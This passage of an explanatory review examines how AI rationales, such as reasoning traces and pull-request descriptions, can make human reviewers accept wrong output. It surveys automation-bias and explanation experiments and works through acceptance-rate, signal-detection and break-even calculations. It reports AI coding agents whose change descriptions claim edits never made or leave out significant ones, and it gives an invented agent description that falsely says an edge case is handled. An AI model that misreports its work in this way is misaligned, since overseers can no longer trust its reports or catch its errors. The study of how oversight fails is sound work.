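# How plausible rationales mislead human overseers during debugging and review

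## What reviewers are asked to judge, and the ways they can be wrong

When an AI system writes code, answers a question or diagnoses a fault, it usually also provides a rationale, which is text giving reasons for the result. The person who must accept, reject or correct the result is the reviewer, also called the overseer in AI safety. A rationale can help reviewers by pointing them to what needs checking, but it can also make a wrong result look right. Evidence on when each happens comes from user studies of explanations, experiments with programmers, and older research on pilots and doctors who follow automated advice.

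Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent, a system that edits files and runs commands on its own, for a function that returns the latest entries in a user's activity log. The agent writes `return entries[-n:]`, which in Python takes the last n items of a list. It then opens a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague must review, and writes in the description that "The function handles n = 0 without a special case, because an empty slice returns an empty list." An empty slice does return an empty list, but the slice here is not empty when n = 0, because minus zero is zero and `entries[0:]` returns the whole list. A user who has chosen to show no history therefore sees all of it. Tests with n = 1 and n = 5 pass, and a reviewer who might have questioned n = 0 has already read that the function handles it correctly.

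The reviewer is usually another programmer on the same team, with a growing queue of changes to review. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, over about a year, changes per developer per month rose 51%, AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth, and the lines of code in each change slightly more than doubled. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figures deserve some caution. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) found much the same strain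 among 2,590 survey respondents at one large software company, and those who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty in keeping up.

### Kinds of rationale

Reviewers meet rationales in several forms, which differ in when the system produces them and what they are about.

- A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates on the way to its answer.
- A summary of a trace is a shorter text that a product displays in place of the trace. Details drop out, and the reader cannot see which.
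- An explanation written after the answer responds to the question "why?" once the answer already exists, so it cannot have shaped that answer.
- A change description is the title and body of a pull request.
- A proposed cause is a claim about why something failed, such as "the cache returns stale data". It affects where a programmer looks next, and so it bears on error attribution, the judgement of which part, step or party caused a failure.

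Most rationales argue only in favour of the output. A two-sided rationale argues both for and against it.

How often change descriptions are wrong depends on what counts as an error. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests from five AI agents. The score reflected whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the task. By this score, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly mismatched the code. Among 432 full or partial mismatches they sorted by hand, 45.4% claimed changes the agent had never made and 22.0% left out significant changes it had made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally agree with their edits.

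Neither result is much help in judging the sentence on n = 0, which names the right function in the right file and is wrong only about how the code behaves. The 1.7% covers crude mismatches, and the score missed almost half of those that human annotators had marked. Pull requests with crude mismatches also seem to fare badly in review. Projects accepted 28.3% of them, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Descriptions that fit the change but are still false are harder for a reviewer to judge.

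### Plausible, correct and faithful

A rationale is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, correct if what it says about the subject is true, and faithful if it reports how the system actually reached its output. People often treat these as the same, and the example shows why they shouldn't.

The sentence on n = 0 is plausible but incorrect. It may well be faithful, though. If the agent left out a check because it relied on the rule about empty slices, the sentence gives the agent's real reason, which is a bad one. A rationale can also be correct but unfaithful. In a different case, the settings page rejects zero, so the function never receives it, and the description gives this as the reason for having no special case. But the agent never looked at the settings page and only guessed correctly. The code is safe to merge, but the reviewer has learned nothing about how careful the agent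 was, and its next guess may be wrong.

Plausibility also varies with the reader. A correct warning that `entries[-0:]` returns the whole list may seem wrong to a newcomer to Python. Plausibility is the only one of the three properties that a reviewer can judge just by reading. Judging correctness requires checking the rationale against the code or the facts, and judging faithfulness requires evidence about the system's inner workings, which reviewers rarely have.

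### The four outcomes of a review

An output is correct or incorrect, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. The table gives invented numbers for a reviewer who has judged 100 code changes.

| | Correct changes | Incorrect changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| Rejected | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The right-acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs the reviewer accepts, here 76 of 80, or 95%. The wrong-acceptance rate is the share of incorrect outputs the reviewer accepts, here 9 of 20, or 45%. Those nine decisions are cases of overreliance, which means following wrong advice or accepting wrong output. False trust is the share of accepted outputs that are incorrect, here 9 of 85, or about 11%.

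False trust is probably the measure that matters most to whoever runs the software, but it depends on how many of the changes are incorrect as well as on the reviewer. If 40 of the 100 changes had been incorrect, a reviewer with the same two acceptance rates would have accepted 57 correct changes and 18 incorrect ones, and false trust would have been 24%.

Overall accuracy can mislead too. A reviewer who accepted all 100 changes without opening them would make the right decision 80 times. This reviewer lacks discrimination, the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, which is separate from how readily one accepts. A rationale that only makes people readier to accept raises the acceptance rates for both correct and incorrect outputs, while one that informs them should widen the gap between the two rates.

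### Automation bias

Psychologists studied wrong acceptance in cockpits decades before programmers had AI agents. For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them into error. They attribute such errors to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue as a mental shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it.

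Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong automated advice without checking it against other information, or despite that information. A reviewer who believes the sentence on n = 0 makes this error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a reviewer skips a changed file because the description leaves it out.

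*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on her work with Mosier, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges, on the same screen, were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid gave a wrong directive on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, with nearly a quarter of students following all six.

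Students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%, but still followed most of its wrong directives. They also did better overall with the aid than without it, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7, so an aid can raise average performance while creating errors that would not otherwise occur. Skitka could count those errors because she had arranged them in advance. Review teams can do the same with planted errors, which are known faults placed in the review stream to measure how often reviewers catch them.

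Some people who decide wrongly after wrong advice would have been wrong anyway. Goddard, whose doctoral thesis contains a systematic review published with colleagues in 2012, therefore preferred to count "negative consultations", in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to a wrong answer after advice. In four studies of clinicians, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI predictions.

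These percentages look small partly because of their denominators. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 general practitioners wrote prescriptions for 520 simulated cases, before and after seeing computer advice that was wrong 30% of the time. They switched from right to wrong in 5.2% of all cases, about 27. But only 156 cases came with wrong advice, and the doctors' first answers were right only about half the time, so there were roughly 78 correct answers that wrong advice could overturn. By this rough estimate, it overturned about a third of them. Overall, the advice still raised accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%.

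The measure only works if people record their own judgement before they see the rationale, which commit-first review requires reviewers to do.

### Wrong suggestions from AI

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the decision. Its main example is an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

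The experiment comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Online workers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", though the researchers had prepared the figures by hand. The workers judged whether each figure was correct, and some had to supply the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. This requirement made them accept more wrong figures, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, but it also made them reject fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other participants, at 68% against 66%. In the terms of the table above, the extra work mostly made people more willing to accept figures.

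The kind of error in the figure mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors in applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. The bug in the activity log is closer to this last kind, because spotting it requires knowing how Python treats minus zero. The finding on attitudes is correlational, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude survey. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

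Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did include such a group. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. When no money was at stake, access to AI cut accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments that scored answers. In the experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. It made no difference whether people had asked for the advice. When it appeared on the screen unrequested, as a change description does, the share who declined fell from 35% to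 1%.

Accuracy with AI improved somewhat, from 11% to 16%, when people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with a reminder at every question. The share who declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%, while paid participants without AI declined 41% of the time. Beck and colleagues, by contrast, saw no benefit from a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. A penalty for each wrong answer may give people a more direct reason to be careful than a prize most of them will not win, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

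Marcoccia and colleagues studied film trivia, which is very different from code review, and used the extreme case of an AI that is almost always wrong. They did not test advice that is usually right. Their result is still relevant to an option that the table of four outcomes leaves out, which is for the reviewer to conclude "I can't tell from this" and then ask for a test or pass the change to someone who knows the code better. If a confident answer makes reviewers do this less often, some changes that needed those checks won't get them.

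### From advice to reasons

In all of these experiments, people responded to advice: a directive, a suggested prescription, an emissions figure, or a brief answer about a film. None compared the same advice with and without an argument for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but says that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

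The sentence on n = 0 could help or mislead a reviewer. It draws attention to a case the reviewer might otherwise never consider, and makes a specific claim that a one-line test would refute. But it also gives the reviewer a reason to skip that test. To find out which effect is stronger, an experimenter has to give reviewers the same buggy code and show the sentence to only some of them.

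## How to tell whether rationales inform reviewers or only persuade them

If reviewers who see the sentence on n = 0 accept the buggy function more often than reviewers who don't, the sentence has misled some of them. But a test with only buggy code can't show whether the sentence misleads people about this bug or makes them more willing to accept any code, and it can't measure any benefit of such sentences when the code is correct. The experimenter also needs correct functions with the same kind of rationales, to compare how often each group accepts correct code and how often it accepts buggy code.

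Suppose reviewers who see only the code accept 80% of correct changes and 40% of incorrect ones. If one kind of rationale raises these rates to 90% and 57%, it only persuades reviewers, because they become more willing to accept changes but no better at telling good code from bad. If another kind leads them to accept 90% of correct changes and 25% of incorrect ones, it informs them, because the gap between the rates grows from 40 points to 65.

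### How much an acceptance counts as evidence

The right-acceptance rate divided by the wrong-acceptance rate measures how strongly an acceptance indicates that a change is correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted change is correct equal the odds before review multiplied by this ratio. In the earlier example of 100 changes, the odds before review were 4 to 1 and the reviewer's rates were 95% and 45%, a ratio of about 2.1. The odds after acceptance were therefore about 8.4 to 1, which matches the 76 correct and 9 incorrect changes that the reviewer accepted.

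False trust more than doubled in that example when 40 of the changes were incorrect instead of 20. The ratio stays the same as long as the reviewer's two rates do, so it is a fairer way to compare reviewers who see different shares of bad code. A ratio of 1 means that an acceptance carries no information. In the example with two kinds of rationale, the ratio starts at 2.0, then falls to 1.6 with the rationale that only persuades or rises to 3.6 with the one that informs.

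The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect changes can mislead when reviewers start out very strict. Suppose they accept 30% of correct changes and 10% of incorrect ones. If a rationale only makes them more lenient, those rates might rise to 57% and 28%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 29, even though the reviewers are no better at judging code. The ratio of the two rates would fall from 3 to about 2.

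Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates the two effects. It assumes that each output leaves the reviewer with an impression of how sound it is, that these impressions follow a bell curve for correct outputs and another for incorrect ones, and that the reviewer accepts whatever falls above some threshold. With R for the right-acceptance rate, W for the wrong-acceptance rate, and z for the function that turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1), the two measures are:

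- discrimination, d′ = z(R) − z(W)
- readiness to accept, c = ½ [z(R) + z(W)]

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives equivalent formulas for tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. It also recommends adding one half to each count, because a reviewer who catches all of the few errors in a short test would otherwise get an infinite score.

Accepting outputs more readily can sometimes be right, because the best threshold for rejection depends on how many outputs are correct and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Reviewers should require stronger evidence of a fault when most outputs are correct, and weaker evidence when missing a fault would do a lot of harm. If 80% of changes are correct and a missed bug is four times as harmful as a needless rejection, these effects cancel out, and a reviewer should reject whenever the evidence favours a fault at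 all. A team whose reviewers reject too much good work might therefore benefit from a rationale that only persuades, but it could probably get the same benefit by telling reviewers how often the AI is right.

### Five displays for the same exam problems

In May 2026, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati published a test of this kind on rationales from language models. They took maths, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exam and recruited online participants who lacked the training to solve them. Each participant judged the AI's answers to eight problems, four of which the AI had got wrong, and earned 25 cents for each right judgement. One group of about 25 people saw only the problem and the answer. Four more groups of about the same size also saw one of the following:

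- the model's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace
- a one-sided explanation, which a model wrote on instructions to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was
- a two-sided rationale

The table gives the published acceptance rates, and the other columns follow from them.

| Shown with the answer | Right-acceptance rate | Wrong-acceptance rate | Gap (points) | Ratio | Discrimination (d′) | Readiness to accept (c) |
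|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 1.11 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 1.39 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 1.29 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 1.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided rationale | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 1.44 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided rationale helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well. People who saw the trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more of the incorrect ones. Accuracy was 60.4% with both the trace and the two-sided rationale, and the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers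 was almost the same. Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided rationale led people to accept more correct answers and reject more incorrect ones than people who saw the answer alone, but people who saw the summary also did both, though by small margins.

A better reading is that the trace both informed and persuaded people. It raised discrimination about as much as the two-sided rationale did, but it also made people readier to accept answers, and the two effects happened to cancel out on wrong answers. The two-sided rationale didn't change readiness to accept, which is why it had the lowest wrong-acceptance rate. The one-sided explanation comes closest to the worry that rationales only persuade, but it raised acceptance of correct answers by 13.6 points, compared with 3.8 for wrong ones.

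None of these differences is very secure. About 25 people judged four wrong answers each, so every wrong-acceptance rate is based on roughly 100 judgements, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points. The standard error is larger if each person's answers tend to be similar, for example because some people accept most things. The two-sided rationale's advantage over the answer alone is 7.3 points, about one standard error, and chance would produce a difference at least that large nearly a third of the time. Comparisons between gaps are noisier, with a standard error of around 10 points. The strongest results are the increases in right acceptance with the trace and with the one-sided explanation, each about two standard errors.

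The two-sided rationales also contained less criticism than their name suggests. For one problem, the AI had correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The case against this answer contained warnings that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or make an error when integrating by parts, but no claim that the AI had done either. The same warnings would apply to almost any solution to the problem. They may have served more as a reminder to be careful than as information about the answer.

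Participants also had no way to check an answer, because Palod and colleagues wanted to study people who can't. When participants saw only the answer, they did little better than chance, so almost any relevant text could help them. A programmer reviewing the activity-log function, however, can check it by running it with n = 0. Because participants had no such check available, the experiment couldn't show whether a rationale makes people skip one.

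Palod and colleagues analysed judgements separately according to whether participants could solve the problem themselves. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly without a rationale, 79.2% with a summary, 63.6% with a trace and 61.5% with a two-sided rationale. When they said they might solve the problem given time, accuracy was 47.4% without a rationale and 64.0% with the two-sided one. When they couldn't solve it, accuracy was highest with the trace, at 58.9%, compared with 46.7% for the answer alone. People who can already judge an answer may gain little from reading a rationale for it. But these groups are small (61.5% could be 8 judgements out of 13), so the ranking of the displays within each group means little.

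### Earlier experiments and a revised paradox

Researchers found signs of indiscriminate acceptance before reasoning traces were common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with 1,626 people in response to earlier studies that seemed to show that explanations make people more accurate. In those studies the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short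 written argument for the LSAT questions.

People judging beer reviews alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88%. On all three tasks, no form of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone. But explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, on beer reviews and LSAT questions, less accurate when it was wrong. Reviews could only be positive or negative, so anyone who misjudged one after a wrong recommendation had accepted that recommendation.

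Overall accuracy hides such a change because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones. In the review tasks, the AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8. If explanations raised acceptance of right recommendations by one percentage point and of wrong ones by five, the gains and losses in accuracy would nearly cancel.

The exception was book reviews, where explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on book reviews and so learned to discount its recommendations. Participants had the chance to learn because they found out after every review whether they had been right.

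Code reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback, and people seem to need it to tell reliable advisers from unreliable ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss science, logic and probability questions with AI advisers that had always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. An experiment that corrects people after every judgement may therefore underestimate how often wrong acceptance happens in a team that discovers a bug months after merging it.

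Even a neutrally worded explanation can make people follow an AI more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Average accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation, and extremely persuasive language didn't increase this further. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

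Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection measures. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some without help and some with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Discrimination did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, a shift that average accuracy did not reveal. The shift was largest among those who also saw an explanation and cues about the AI's uncertainty. People with more knowledge of the task discriminated better, but their thresholds were no steadier. The study measured readiness to report a theme, which is not quite the same as readiness to accept advice, because the AI could also advise that the theme was absent.

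In one experiment by Cohen, Feng, Bloch and Kraus, 100 people were given abstract visual puzzles in five conditions. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who had read a written explanation recovered from the error 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who had instead seen the AI's estimated probability of being right. This account comes from SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a blog post that compares the paper's first version, *The Persuasion Paradox* (2026), with its August revision, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*.

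When the AI was right, 84.2% of people with explanations agreed with it, compared with 75.8% of those with probabilities. When it was wrong, at most 83.8% and 62.5% accepted its answer. These are upper limits because they count everyone who failed to recover, including any who picked a different wrong answer. If nearly everyone who failed had followed the AI, people with explanations would have accepted right answers barely more often than wrong ones, so their acceptance would have been almost no evidence that the AI was right. People with probabilities would have accepted right answers about 1.2 times as often as wrong ones.

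The revision keeps both recovery figures but, according to SmarterArticles, gives p = .055 for differences in recovery across the four kinds of AI support. If the kind of support made no difference, differences at least this large would appear in about one in 18 experiments. The result is suggestive. With only 20 people in each condition, a real effect could easily miss the usual cutoff of .05, and it could also be much smaller than the one observed. According to the new abstract, no single strategy works everywhere.

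One reason for that conclusion is a second experiment, in which 80 people answered ten LSAT questions with an AI that was right on 60% of them. According to SmarterArticles, people who read explanations from a language model answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for explanations by human experts, 48.5% for the AI's answer alone and 47.0% for probabilities. The model's explanations informed people on this task, because those who read them did better than people with probabilities both when the AI was wrong and when it was right. They recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, against 35.0%, and the figures imply that they accepted about 89% of its right answers, against about 55%.

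That is hard to reconcile with Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people worse at LSAT questions when the AI was wrong. Who wrote the explanations may account for some of the difference. In the earlier experiment, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each wrong answer, and a person's argument may hide the flaw better than a model's own. The task may also matter, because LSAT readers can compare an explanation with the passage in front of them, which is much harder when the explanation describes a visual pattern. Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the style of explanation between their two experiments, so their results can't show which of these mattered.

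### Traces that make reviewers stricter

Language models also review other models' work, and the same test applies to them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, each of which either met a user's stated criteria or broke one of them. The models could always see the customer review that revealed the violation. Some recommendations came with no account of how the assistant had reached them, and others came with accounts of increasing detail. For each bad recommendation, the most detailed account included a false statement that the assistant had verified the criterion the recommendation broke.

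Despite the false claims, the models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail. But more detail made some of them reject more good ones. The most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of good recommendations when it saw no account and 96% when it saw the most detailed one. A test that counted only missed errors would not have detected this increase. Two models that were more advanced barely changed. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the effect to reviews that didn't name the restaurant, which left the models unable to confirm the account's claims.

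These results show why the direction of the effect needs measuring, though they don't show that people would respond in the same way. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written explanations. The explanations improved accuracy on none of five tasks but raised the judges' stated confidence. A control condition with placebo text showed that this rise came from the presence of text, whatever its content. An experiment with human reviewers could include a similar group, who would read a passage as long and as fluent as the rationale but irrelevant to whether the code works. If acceptance rises as much in that group as in the group with real rationales, the content of the rationales is probably not the cause.

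### Why trust ratings can't replace acceptance rates

Asking reviewers whether a rationale helped them, or how far they trust the AI, takes much less work than assembling outputs whose correctness is known. But the test requires knowing how often reviewers accept correct outputs and how often they accept incorrect ones, and a single rating can't show both. A reviewer who gives an AI five out of seven for trust might accept 90% of its correct outputs and 20% of its incorrect ones, or 90% of both. At best, the rating reflects how readily the reviewer accepts outputs. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that had measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. They argue for measuring this directly because a person can trust a system highly without assessing its advice.

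People can rate a rationale as more helpful without judging more accurately. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divided reasoning traces for maths word problems into self-contained steps, so that readers could check one step at a time. Eighty people each judged four solutions, two of them wrong. Those given the new format rated it easier to use and more useful than the others rated ordinary traces. But readers of the new format judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for readers of ordinary traces, a difference that chance could easily explain. The new traces were about three times as long, which may have offset the benefit of their structure. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, 53% of participants found expert-written explanations of beer reviews helpful, compared with 38% for the AI's explanations,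 but the experts' explanations did not improve accuracy over the AI's.

Palod and colleagues asked participants after each judgement whether the rationale had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes 83.0% of the time for one-sided explanations, 72.4% for two-sided rationales, 64.0% for summaries and 56.5% for reasoning traces. Yet the one-sided explanations had the least to do with how the AI reached its answer, because a model wrote them after the AI had answered.

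The published percentages can be converted back into counts, which give the acceptance rates below. When participants called a reasoning trace helpful, they had accepted 89% of the correct answers and 84% of the incorrect ones, so their acceptance was almost no guide to whether an answer was correct. When they called a trace unhelpful, they had accepted 53% of the correct answers and 22% of the incorrect ones. When participants called a two-sided rationale helpful, they had accepted 73% of the correct answers and 45% of the incorrect ones. Participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer. Either way, a team that kept the traces its reviewers liked best would be selecting for cases in which the reviewers had accepted nearly every answer.

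Trust ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people who reported more trust in the AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of .425), though trust left about 82% of the variation in how often they followed it unexplained. People with more trust also used the underlying evidence less when they decided (a correlation of −.29), and one participant said they had to check the AI's claims because they didn't trust it. These correlations don't show that raising trust would make people check less. But a team that treats rising trust as a sign of better review could miss that its reviewers are using the evidence less.

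## When to show reviewers a rationale and when to withhold it

Many of the rationales in these experiments made people accept more of the correct outputs and more of the incorrect ones. Whether to show reviewers such a rationale depends on how often the AI is right, how large each effect is, and how much worse it is to miss an error than to reject good work.

### The break-even point

Let p be the share of correct outputs. Suppose the rationale makes reviewers g percentage points more accurate when the output is correct and l points less accurate when it is incorrect. Showing the rationale then raises average accuracy if p·g > (1 − p)·l.

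This treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is rarely true in review. If a needless rejection costs a programmer an hour of extra work and a merged bug costs the team ten hours, the loss should count ten times as much. With k for that factor, the rationale is worth showing if

p·g > k·(1 − p)·l

or, put another way, if the AI's accuracy is above the break-even point k·l / (g + k·l).

In the earlier invented example, a rationale that only persuaded reviewers raised acceptance from 80% to 90% for correct changes and from 40% to 57% for incorrect ones, so g is 10 and l is 17. Out of 100 changes, 80 of them correct, reviewers who see this rationale accept 8 more good changes and about 3.4 more bad ones. Showing it is worthwhile if a merged bug is twice as harmful as a needless rejection, but not if the bug is three times as harmful. The informative rationale lowered acceptance of incorrect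 changes, so it caused no loss and would be worth showing whatever the AI's accuracy.

### An experiment that measured both effects

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, estimated the gain and the loss from explanations with 257 medical students in Wuhan, in their fourth to sixth year. Each student read 15 cases from a bank of Chinese medical exam questions and divided 100 points among five drugs to show which they thought was right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right on 73.4% of the questions in the bank, and divided the points again. About half the students also saw a written explanation of the advice. Accuracy here means the share of points a student put on the right drug.

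When the AI's advice was right, average accuracy was 87.4% without an explanation and 93.7% with one, a gain of 6.3 points. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 14.3% without an explanation and 9.4% with one, a loss of 4.9 points. Explanations are therefore worth showing if the AI is right more than about 44% of the time, assuming all mistakes are equally bad. If mistakes caused by wrong advice are ten times as bad as other mistakes, that threshold rises to about 89%. At the AI's actual accuracy, explanations were worth showing as long as mistakes caused by wrong advice were less than about 3.5 times as bad as others.

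For a doctor choosing a drug, k may well be close to 1, because the wrong drug harms the patient whether the doctor ignored good advice or followed bad advice. Higher values of k suit accept-or-reject decisions, where the two mistakes have different consequences. A code review team shouldn't use the 89% figure, because its own gain and loss could be very different.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 1.8 to 8.0 points for the loss and 4.9 to 7.7 for the gain. For k = 1, the break-even point is 19% at the most favourable ends of both intervals and 62% at the least favourable. The AI's accuracy is above that whole range, so explanations probably did raise average accuracy, but the limit of 3.5 on k is much less certain.

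Another draft of this study, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports inconsistent figures. Its abstract gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, and its introduction adds a net benefit of 3.2, but weighting 4.3 and 4.6 by the AI's accuracy gives a net benefit of only 1.9. The draft's text calculates the 3.2 from a gain of 6.0 and a loss of 4.4, while its main table has the same gain of 6.3 and loss of 4.9 as the December 2025 version. The table's figures are the ones to use because they imply a net benefit of 3.3 points, which is about the difference between the overall averages for the groups with and without explanations. With the abstract's figures, the break-even point would be 52% for k = 1 and 91% for k = 10.

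A net benefit doesn't prove that the explanations informed anyone, because the AI was more accurate than the students, who averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test. A student who put all 100 points on the AI's choice every time could have expected to average about 73%, slightly more than any group did.

### How much harm the bare recommendation does

Khanna and colleagues report that students who initially had the right answer put an average of 79.9% of their points on the right drug before seeing wrong advice from an AI. That average fell to 35.7% after they saw the wrong recommendation alone, and to 21.3% after they saw it with an explanation. The recommendation accounted for a drop of about 44 percentage points and the explanation for another 14. A team that hides rationales but still shows the AI's verdict would therefore leave most of this problem in place.

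The explanation helped students most when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. These students put 74.6% of their points on the right drug without an explanation and 88.4% with one. When a student's first answer and the advice were both right, the explanation added less than a point.

The form of the recommendation also mattered. Some students saw a single drug, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. The table gives their accuracy after they saw the advice.

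| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single drug | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Single drug, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made explanations more harmful, because explaining wrong advice lowered performance by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without them. The difference between those losses is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance. The conclusion also leaves out the benefit of showing probabilities. When the advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities with an explanation did slightly better than students who saw a single drug with no explanation.

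On these figures, a single explained recommendation is the best of the four options if k is below about 2.5. Above that, showing probabilities without an explanation is best. A team that worries mainly about missed errors could therefore try replacing the rationale with an estimate of how likely the output is to be wrong, if that estimate is reasonably accurate.

### Who benefits and who loses

The same explanations had different effects on different students. Khanna and colleagues split the students at the median by the accuracy of their first answers, and again by their confidence in those answers. The break-even points below follow from the published effects.

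| Students' first answers | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Break-even, k = 1 | Break-even, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, more sure | +5.0 | −5.9 | 54% | 92% |
| More accurate, less sure | +3.6 | −12.4 | 78% | 97% |
| Less accurate, more sure | +14.9 | −3.7 | 20% | 71% |
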